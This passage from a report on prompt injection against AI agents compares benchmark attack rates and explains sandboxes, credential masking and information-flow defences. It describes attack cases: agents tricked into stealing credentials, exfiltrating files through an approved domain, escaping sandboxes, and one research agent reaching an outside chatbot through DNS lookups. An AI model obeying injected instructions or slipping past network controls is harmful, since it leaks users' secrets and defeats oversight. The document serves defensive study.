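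Limits on an agent's write access have to cover everything a later job will trust. Cline's triage job could not change code, but it could write to a cache that a later job trusted, and that was enough for an attack. Maintainers can avoid most of this risk by having the agent only propose a label, which a second job without a model checks against a fixed list before applying it. If the agent's job has no shell, write permissions or publishing credentials, an attacker who fools it can do little more than get an issue mislabeled.

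## How often do current models follow injected instructions?

The best current models almost never follow an injection from a fixed collection of known attacks, but an attacker that has practised on the same tasks can still get most of them to follow one in nearly every task. Both findings come from the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The gap between the two results depends on who writes the attacks, how many attempts the attacker gets, and, for Fable, which model actually answers.

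### Training and injection probes

Developers train a model to resist injections by exposing it to them and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with Gemini and called it model hardening. An automated attacker generated injections that tried to extract sensitive information in a large set of realistic scenarios, and Google then trained Gemini further to ignore them and follow the original request. Google reported that attacks succeeded less often and that performance on normal tasks hardly changed.

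OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an attacking model that learned through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In outline, a round of this kind of training works as follows:

1. The model receives a user's request and starts working on it with tools.
2. The attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read, such as a file or a web page.
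3. A check establishes whether the model carried out the planted instruction and whether it completed the user's task.
4. The model earns a reward for completing the task without obeying the attacker. The attacker earns one for an injection that works, so later rounds are harder.

The reward has to depend on completing the user's task as well as resisting the attack. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by ignoring every instruction in tool output, including genuine setup steps.

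The model also learns only from the attacks the attacker finds. That would explain why the plain instruction in Ye and colleagues' experiment usually failed on OpenAI's 2025 models but worked on more than half of the pages with imitated reasoning added.

An injection probe adds a second check without changing the model. Anthropic runs probes in many of its products and pairs them with the action classifier in auto mode. It argues that an attack would have to get past each layer independently. The two layers act at different points, but together they are much stronger than either alone only if they tend to miss different attacks.

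### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and gives every model the same test, but a model can do well by recognising familiar attacks. Google similarly argues in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. In its own test, automated attackers repeatedly improve an injection. The finished injection has to extract private details from conversations the attacker has never seen, which is harder than provoking a generic bad answer.

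One of these attackers writes several injections, tries them on the target, discards the ones that fail and refines the promising ones. SecurityWeek reported that its success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Training caused the drop, but the attacker still succeeded more than half the time.

Those Gemini models are now old, but the lesson about testing still applies. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

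Results also depend on what the tester counts. If an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and 80 of the 8,000 attempts succeed, the attack success rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario, which counts a scenario if at least one attempt succeeds, is 2.5% if all 80 successes fall in one scenario and 100% if every scenario has two. The rate per attempt is more relevant when an attacker sends one email to thousands of people, and the rate per scenario when an attacker can keep trying against one target.

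### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Their team includes employees of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

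Gray Swan turned the competition attacks into a benchmark. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use (operating a graphical interface). The attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft, destroyed files or an unauthorised payment. After removing duplicates, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across many of the target models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competition's participants had not attacked, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than other models.

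The rates below give the chance of at least one success within the stated number of attempts. Those for the two GPT models come from OpenAI, which used a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% |
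| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison, where most of the others had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use, with an attack success rate of 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. These rates are based on only five successes in 7,124 runs.

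The test conditions do not obviously favour Anthropic. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection probes, while other developers' public services may have had safeguards. OpenAI states that Astra did. But the attacks are fixed, so the table mostly ranks models by their resistance to methods that people had found by spring 2026. It also leaves out hostile code that an agent runs as part of its task, which CIPR measured.

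### Shade, an attacker that practises

For coding, Anthropic also uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its injections. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then runs Shade unchanged against the newest models on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The September card has results for two versions of Shade. The later version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

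Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios, out of 40, with at least one success. All four models used extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting:

| Model | Earlier Shade | Earlier Shade, probes on | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
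| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, while the earlier Shade succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios. Shade made more attempts, but that explains only part of the difference, because its success rate on a single attempt was also higher, at 9.26% compared with 0.1% on the benchmark.

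The attacks themselves seem to account for most of the remaining difference. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of Fable 5.1's requests in both tests, so the two sets of attacks can be compared on the same model. Opus 4.8 failed once in 1,653 runs (0.06%) on the Gray Swan benchmark, and on 9.77% of the requests it answered against the earlier Shade. The scenarios also differed, but Shade had practised on its own scenarios against models from the same family, whereas the benchmark's attacks were written without such practice.

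Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and hundreds of attempts would increase their chance of getting caught. This reasoning fits an attacker who plants text in a README and waits. It fits attacks on agents in public repositories less well, since an attacker can copy the agent's workflow and practise in private, as Khan did with Cline's.

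### Why Fable did worse than Sonnet

The earlier Shade succeeded about 30 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Sonnet 5, even though Fable 5.1 is the more capable model. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap to a misuse safeguard, which has Opus 4.8 answer in Fable's place when a classifier flags a dangerous cybersecurity request. The injections in these tests involve actions such as stealing data, so they can easily look like hacking requests.

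Of the requests that got a valid response, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, 99% of those sent to Fable 5, 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. VentureBeat reported a similar result to Fable's from an earlier test of Opus 4.8 alone, in which the Shade attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards.

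The explanation is convincing for the ranking but doesn't fit every number. If Opus 4.8 had failed as often when standing in for Opus 5, those requests alone would have given Opus 5 a rate of at least 5.6%, twice what Gray Swan measured. The 369 requests answered directly are also a selected group. The classifier had found nothing wrong with them, so they may have contained milder attacks.

The stronger Shade provides better evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and resisted every attack, whereas Fable 5 and Opus 5 each failed on some requests they answered themselves. All the successful attacks against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests. This works out to attacks succeeding on nearly 90% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered.

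For a user, the behavior of the whole product, including the replacement model, matters more than the original model's own resistance to injection. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. Until that improves, a safeguard against people who misuse the model also makes the agent easier for attackers to exploit.

### What the stronger attacker changed

The results for Opus 5 are the clearest reason not to rely on one measurement. With the same model and scenarios, a better attacker raised the success rate from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic does not consider the new Shade representative of real threats, but will use it as its main coding test. This is sensible, because a test in which almost every attack fails can no longer distinguish a good defence from a slightly better one.

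Sonnet 5 resisted best. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against it with thinking and 40.30% without. But thinking is not a dependable defence, because attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more often with it (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). Some older comparisons of this kind are wrong because runs labelled "without thinking" in previous cards had used it, as Gray Swan found.

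The probes prevented 70% to 85% of successful attacks by the earlier version of Shade, depending on the model. Against the stronger version, they prevented about 80% for Opus 5, 61% for Fable 5 and 19% for Sonnet 5. Attacks that fool Sonnet 5 may be better disguised and so harder for a probe to spot, but the published results don't include a test of this. They also omit how often the probes flag harmless tool output, which determines how strict a developer can make them.

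Probes make a single injection attempt less likely to succeed, but they usually would not stop an attacker who can make 200 attempts. With probes on, the stronger Shade still broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for every model.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Sonnet 5 against the earlier Shade, p is 0.3% and k is 200:

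1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

The formula predicts that Shade will break 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%), but it broke seven (17.5%). Sonnet 5's roughly 24 failures in 8,000 attempts were therefore clustered in a few weak scenarios.

An extreme example shows why clustering has this effect. If ten of 100 scenarios each fall to 3% of attempts and the other 90 never fall, the average success rate is again 0.3%. After 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken the ten weak ones and none of the others, so the share of broken scenarios is 10% instead of 45%. In general, if scenario i has success rate pᵢ, the expected share is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. This can never exceed the value of the formula at the average rate, because each increase in pᵢ adds less than the one before.

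Older results follow the same pattern. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates were lower, so the model must have been far more resistant in some situations than in others.

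Because successful injections cluster in certain scenarios, the average success rate is a poor guide to any one user's risk. If a project's triage agent receives a hundred hostile issues, a 1% success rate implies a 63% chance of at least one successful injection, assuming the attempts are independent. The project's actual risk may be much lower, or it may be one of the weak cases, where an injection succeeds within the first few issues. An adaptive attacker can also exceed the estimate by learning from earlier attempts. Knowing which scenarios failed is more useful to a developer than a more precise average, because it shows what to fix.

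### Browsers, computer use and whole machines

Coding was Fable 5.1's worst setting against Shade but one of its best on the Gray Swan benchmark. The pattern was reversed for computer use. Only two of Shade's 2,800 attempts against Fable succeeded across 14 computer-use scenarios. Opus 4.8 answered 10% of Fable's requests in those scenarios, which probably explains much of the contrast with coding. Opus 5 failed five times, always in the same scenario.

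Anthropic tested browser use separately, in 110 environments that it had kept out of training. Professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and each newer model then faced ten attempts per environment. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 2.09% against Opus 5 and 0.28% against Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1's 29 failures occurred in ten environments, whereas the formula would predict failures in 26. Of the 29 failures, 21 came from sessions in which an older model had taken over.

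With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against any of these three models, and one succeeded against Fable 5. As in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, the testers had prepared the attacks against an older model, so the results don't measure how often an attacker who adapts to auto mode would succeed.

LivePI, which tested OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, gives a less flattering comparison because it includes attacks through a group chat that worked on every model. The leaderboard Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists the rates by model. The last column removes the 15 group-chat attacks from the total of 169:

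| Model | All attacks | Without the group-chat attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 3 of 154 (2%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 13 of 154 (8%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 31 of 154 (20%) |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 32 of 154 (21%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 35 of 154 (23%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed almost three times as often as Opus 4.6 across all the attacks, and nearly twelve times as often when the group-chat attacks are excluded. A weakness in how an agent treats one source can hide large differences between models, and choosing a different model would not have fixed it. Later models have replaced all five, so the table is better evidence of how much developers' models differed in spring 2026 than of current failure rates.

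### Which developers publish comparable figures

Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed about prompt injection. Only Anthropic published success rates for increasing numbers of attempts, and only Anthropic compared results with safeguards on and off.

OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the Gray Swan result and an internal test with GPT-Red, in which the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so Gray Swan's outside benchmark is more informative. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but on Gray Swan's attacks the figure was 8.5%.

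In a further experiment, OpenAI gave the models a browsing task near a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the setup to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra interacted with the board in 27%. This is a large improvement within one generation and is consistent with the Gray Swan results. The card's section on prompt injection has no equivalent of the Shade tables, so readers can't tell from it how Astra would do against an attacker that had practised on its coding tasks.

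The 9.2% figure for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Anthropic's card. The 2025 results for Gemini 2.5 come from a different attack and task. Neither is a sound basis for estimating how Gemini 4 would do.

Anthropic's newer releases appear to continue the trend. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every injection test reported, and the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls it more resistant. Opus 5.5 could still fail often in coding, since the stronger Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 91% of attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also became much better at ignoring hidden commands, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

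Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so Fable 5.1's rates describe a model one version old. The new system card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An older model sometimes answers in place of Fable, and a change in how often that happens could alter the rates as much as better training would.

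## What limits the damage when the model is fooled?

An attacker with as much practice as Shade had can fool current Claude models in most coding scenarios, even with injection probes on. Few attackers can practise that much, but anyone who runs an agent on strangers' text should assume that some injection will work and decide beforehand what a successful injection could access.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because this was direct injection, the instructions came from the user, which left no grounds for a model trained to put the user first to refuse them,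 or for a classifier that checks what the user wanted to block them. Blocking requests to unknown addresses would have prevented the theft, and so would keeping the credentials file where the agent could not read it.

### The parts of a sandbox

Commands need separate limits on reading and writing files. A command that can read the home folder can find SSH keys, and one that can write there can add a line to .bashrc to run again later. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap to give each command a restricted view of the filesystem, and macOS has a built-in equivalent called Seatbelt. Programs that a command starts inherit its limits, so a hostile test cannot escape them by launching another program.

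A sandbox that restricts network access usually gives the command no direct connection. Its requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them only to approved hosts. This also blocks some legitimate work, because tools that ignore the proxy, such as most database drivers, cannot connect even to an approved host.

Limits on file access and network access are each weak without the other. Anthropic points out that a command with an open network connection can send out any SSH key it can read, and a command that can write anywhere can plant a backdoor that later gives it network access.

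Many credentials are in environment variables, which limits on file access do not hide. The sandbox has to remove those variables or replace their values before the command starts.

The user can discard the whole environment after the task, which also removes any background program or altered start-up file. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last for one session. A sandbox on a laptop usually works on the real project folder, so whatever a command writes there remains. A virtual machine is harder to break out of than a container because it has its own kernel, the core of the operating system, while a container shares the host's.

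According to the 2026 paper *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a sandbox gives full protection only if it covers every route by which the agent can act. The sandboxes in current products leave some of those routes uncovered.

### What coding agents enforce by default

The documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI describes these defaults for agents on the user's own machine:

| | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Codex's default mode |
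|---|---|---|
| Switched on at first | no | yes |
| Where commands can write | project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | the workspace |
| What commands can read | almost the whole computer, including credential files | files, unless the user blocks particular ones |
| Network | no host until someone approves it | off |

By default, Codex and Claude Code both protect the user's files from changes better than they protect secrets from being read. In Codex, a permission profile can make chosen files unreadable while still letting the agent edit the project. Claude Code has one setting that blocks reading outside the working folders and another that hides individual credentials, but only those the user lists.

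Claude Code's sandbox also leaves gaps. It confines only shell commands, so the file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and in bypassPermissions mode this retry needs no approval. The same mode lets sandboxed commands contact unapproved hosts. A user who turns on the sandbox and then turns off all prompts may therefore have almost no boundary left. Three settings prevent this by making Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable, forbidding retries outside it, and refusing every host that is not on the approved list. Even then, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient for unattended runs and recommends putting the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

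Codex has safer defaults, but its users can also turn them off. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to full access because they are frustrated that even routine network calls need approval. OpenAI doesn't allow its own staff to do this. Its rules require a sandbox, allow connections to expected destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

Codex's MCP servers have also been a gap in its sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of confining one with Codex's sandbox command. GitHub Copilot and Cursor now also have built-in sandboxes, according to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026).

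Another approach is to run commands outside the user's own system. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototype tools, released in November 2026, that make Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent Pi run every command in a Linux sandbox that can reach only chosen folders and network hosts. A fooled model then can't run commands on the user's own system. The tools do less against flaws like GitSpawn, in which the harness itself starts the attacker's program.

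### What a working sandbox leaves open

An agent that repairs a project has to be able to change it, and the user later opens the changed project outside the sandbox. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reported that programs on the host can act on what a sandboxed agent wrote. Claude Code therefore blocks commands from writing to certain files even inside the project folder, including its own settings, Git hooks and the folder where Visual Studio Code keeps its tasks. This closes the best-known routes out of the sandbox, but Ana will eventually run the date library's tests on her own machine, and the agent may have rewritten them. The agent's changes can also include workflow files, which a build service runs after the next push (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

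An approved address can also be an exit. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's own servers, because the product needs them. Outside researchers found that this was enough to steal files:

1. The user's folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an access key belonging to the attacker.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
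3. It uploaded them to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy saw an approved address and forwarded the request, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

Anthropic fixed this by having the proxy forward only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. It now treats each entry on the list as permission to use everything the domain offers, which is more accurate than calling it a "safe address". By that standard, many lists permit a lot. The set-up in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) blocks all addresses by default but allows GitHub, PyPI and Hugging Face, where strangers can publish. Download counts on Hugging Face once revealed a key. Anthropic also warns that its proxy normally relies on the hostname a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list.

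A network filter can miss an entire kind of traffic. According to *Tracekit Box*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox, with no attacker involved, had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the filter did not cover.

Isolation also makes an agent harder for defenders to watch. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export its event logs afterwards, but this is slower than watching an attack as it happens.

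### Keeping credentials outside

Some tasks need a credential, and an agent that can read one can leak it. The solution is to let the agent use a credential it never holds. Claude Code offers this as masking, which works as follows for a GitHub token:

1. The user marks the token for masking and names the hosts that may receive it.
2. Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the token, with a new placeholder for each session.
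3. A command sends a request to GitHub that contains the placeholder.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the host, inserts the real token and sends the request on.

If hostile code uploads every environment variable it can find, the attacker gets a useless string instead of the token. This protection requires the user to enable decryption in the proxy, a feature Anthropic still calls experimental. The user should also specify which hosts should receive the token, since the proxy otherwise inserts it into requests to any approved host.

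Masking protects the token from theft but not from misuse. While the agent is running, an injected command can make any GitHub request the token permits, and the proxy will sign it. In Invariant's GitHub demonstration, the attacker exploited an agent that used the user's token and never needed the token itself. The token therefore also needs narrow permissions. Anthropic combines the two measures in its cloud sessions, where a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues more limited credentials for use inside. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise tells developers to protect credentials as well as isolate the work and restrict its network access.

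### Restricting the agent by what it has read

A list restricting which addresses an agent can contact applies the same limits whatever the agent has read. Fetching a page is usually harmless, but it can leak a secret if the agent has just read one and puts it in the address. Several designs therefore track where the agent's information came from and tighten the limits only when necessary.

#### CaMeL fixes the plan first

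In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model writes a short program of tool calls from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted text, such as a date from an email. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

The design guarantees that injected text cannot add a step to the program. The text can still corrupt a value, for example by supplying a false date, so the policies must specify which values may come from untrusted sources. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) attributes the protection to keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

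That works when the steps are clear from the request. But Ana's agent has to see why the test fails before anyone can say what to do next. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that CaMeL's published tests covered web and email agents, so they do not settle how much this matters for programming.

#### FIDES labels the data

FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, every piece of data carries two labels. One is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the other is L for public or H for secret. Anything the agent derives from several pieces takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

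(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

If the agent reads a secret design document and then a stranger's web page, whatever it writes next is labeled both secret and untrusted. A policy engine outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. One policy permits consequential actions, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Another permits sending data only to people who are allowed to read it.

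With labels alone, one untrusted email would block most of the agent's later actions. FIDES therefore stores such data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable on without reading its contents, for instance to forward an email. It can also have a second, isolated model answer a question about the contents. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the reply carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. A policy can therefore allow the planning model to see it.

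If the labels and policies are correct, data cannot flow directly into a forbidden call, even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. This guarantee doesn't cover what someone could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls, and it doesn't stop an injection from producing a false summary.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES, excluding three that the researchers said the benchmark had wrongly counted. When FIDES ran without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, so hiding data in variables alone did not stop every injection.

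Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and FIDES completed about 50%. With the same policies applied, the ordinary agent completed 42%. OpenAI's o1 handled the variables better, and today's models would probably do better still. But some of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as a coding agent does with a README. The policy blocked the resulting transfers because injections work the same way.

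### Why bash is hard to label

FIDES can check a call to an email tool because developers know what the tool reads, what it changes and who receives the result. This is much harder to tell from the text of a shell command. `npm test` might read one file or the whole home folder, and it might contact a server, depending on code that strangers may have written. A policy that treated every command as if it read the whole home folder and contacted a server would block most of the agent's work.

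Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, address this by watching what a command does instead of predicting it. Their shell runs each command in a sandbox, records every file it opens and every host it contacts, and combines the labels:

label of the command = label of the context ⊔ labels of the files opened ⊔ labels of the hosts contacted

FLOWSH writes file changes to a temporary layer. When the command ends, FLOWSH checks the command's label and either applies the changes or asks the user about them. It has to check network requests before they leave, because data can't be taken back once a server has received it. Labels stay attached to files, so a secret is still labeled secret if the agent saves it and reads it again a week later.

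The test assumed a completely fooled model: once the injected text reached the context, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Kim and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Sol and compared FLOWSH with three ordinary sandboxes. The standard one was modelled on Claude Code's. These are the results with nobody available to approve anything:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Office and research tasks completed | Terminal tasks completed |
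|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The standard sandbox completed more tasks than FLOWSH. It failed to stop an attack three times, and each time it was the same attack, which wrote a task file for Visual Studio Code. Claude Code's documentation lists the folder for such files as protected, so a well-configured sandbox might have matched FLOWSH on these attacks. FLOWSH has the advantage that nobody needs to identify the right folder in advance, though it does depend on correct labels.

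FLOWSH's failures were also concentrated in tasks that combined untrusted data with secrets. Without approvals, it completed only 6 of the 27 office and research runs of this kind, but all 24 of the others. Combining untrusted data with secrets creates the conditions of the lethal trifecta, and no choice of labels makes such tasks safe. With an approver who never made a mistake, FLOWSH completed 88.2% of the office and research runs and asked for approval about once per completed task. On terminal tasks it asked 0.4 times per completed task, while making the lax sandbox equally safe would have taken 9.7 requests. Real users make mistakes, but they might read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Tasks took 17% to 34% longer with FLOWSH than in the lax sandbox.

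The labels are coarser than the guarantee might suggest. All of GitHub gets one label, whoever wrote the text. The tests treated package registries as trusted, although anyone can publish a package there. The tests also included no attacks on the terminal tasks, whose files started out as trusted. Ana would have to label the date library as untrusted, so her agent would work with untrusted data from the first file it opened. FLOWSH would still protect her secrets and start-up files, but it would not restrict changes to the project itself.

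### CapScope gives each agent its own permissions

CapScope, the design by Bouras and colleagues, was built for coding agents and uses no data labels. It limits what each agent may do:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. The harness turns the prediction into a fixed list of permissions, which no text in the repository can extend.
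3. A coordinating agent divides the work among helpers. Each helper gets only permissions from the list that its own job requires.
4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

Suppose one helper runs the date library's tests and another edits the code. If the test report contains an injected instruction to change a source file, the first helper reads it but has no permission to write files. A single set of permissions for the whole task would have to include write access for editing the code, so the helper reading the report would have it too.

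The guarantee is that nothing in the repository can give an agent a permission outside the original list. Bouras and colleagues measured the effect on five small Python repairs, with injections in READMEs, rules files, skills, code comments and test output. Each injection asked the agent to change a project file or run a utility that the repair did not need. The model was qwen3.5-flash, and each row covers 75 runs:

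| Permissions | Runs in which the injected action happened | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One list for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The model was still easy to fool. It proposed the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs, but the harness usually refused to carry it out. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the coordinating agent reads before it grants permissions. The repairs were only slightly worse, but the runs took more than twice as long on average, partly because the model kept repeating refused calls.

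The comparison between the last two rows is convincing because both used lists that a model had written for the task in advance, but it covers only five small repairs and one model. In a large migration, it would be much harder for a model to predict what the task needs from file names alone.

CapScope also checks only the command, not what it does once it runs. An agent with permission to run the tests will run any hostile code in them, so the line in Ana's test file would still create hello.txt. A permitted search command can likewise read files outside the project. Bouras and colleagues say their design also needs a sandbox.

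### Simpler rules

Most developers can't add labels or separate permissions to a commercial agent, but they can decide what to combine in one session. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, an agent that runs without supervision should have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally.

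The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property covers making changes as well as communicating. It still permits an agent without access to private data to read strangers' text and delete files, which is all an agent would need to carry out the instruction in jqwik. A user who allows that combination needs a backup of everything the agent can change.

Official advice is less specific. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers a rule of thumb that an agent working on an unknown repository should have no more access than the repository's author would get. The US standards institute NIST includes least privilege in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, and applies it both to users and to processes acting for them, which include an agent with a shell. Neither principle specifies which hosts to allow, but both rule out the common practice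 of giving the agent full access to the user's account.

*Sandlock* (2026) offers a more practical refinement: splitting a task into stages with different limits. For example, installing packages needs the network, but running the tests afterwards often does not. Ideally, no stage both reads untrusted text and has network access. Coding tasks rarely divide so neatly, since installing packages already runs strangers' code. Even so, cutting off network access after installation prevents later stages from sending data out over the network.

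### A set-up for an unknown repository

Suppose Ana wants her agent to repair the date library without asking her anything. The library is public, so its code is not secret. The following set-up gives up access to private data and keeps the shell:

1. Ana creates a new virtual machine without her home folder, SSH keys or browser data. She installs a current version of the harness there and clones the library, so that no Git settings arrive with it.
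2. The whole harness runs inside the machine as an ordinary user, including its file tools and any hooks. She connects no MCP servers and supplies no GitHub token.
3. The machine's only route to the network is a proxy outside it, which also handles name lookups. The proxy holds a separate key for the model provider, with a low spending limit. It adds this key to model requests, rejects any other key and blocks the provider's file-upload service.
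4. For the installation, the proxy also allows the package registry. Ana closes that route before the agent starts on the repair.
5. She leaves web search off or restricts it to stored pages. In Codex with full access, she has to set this explicitly.
6. The agent works without confirmation. An action classifier can stay on as an extra check, but nothing here depends on it.
7. Ana exports the changes as a patch, a text file listing the altered lines, and reads it. She looks hardest at tests, build scripts, rules files and workflow files. She applies the patch to a clean clone and tests it in another disposable machine.
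8. She deletes the virtual machine and revokes the key.

An attack could still arrive through any of the three channels:

| Channel | What an attacker could still do | What the set-up prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | run code in the virtual machine through settings, tests or a fooled model, and influence the patch | reading Ana's files or surviving on her computer |
| Web page | have the agent install a malicious package while the registry is open, or copy insecure code | fetching a further script from the attacker's site |
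| Tool output | mislead the agent with a false error message or test report | using Ana's accounts, since no tool or token gives access to them |

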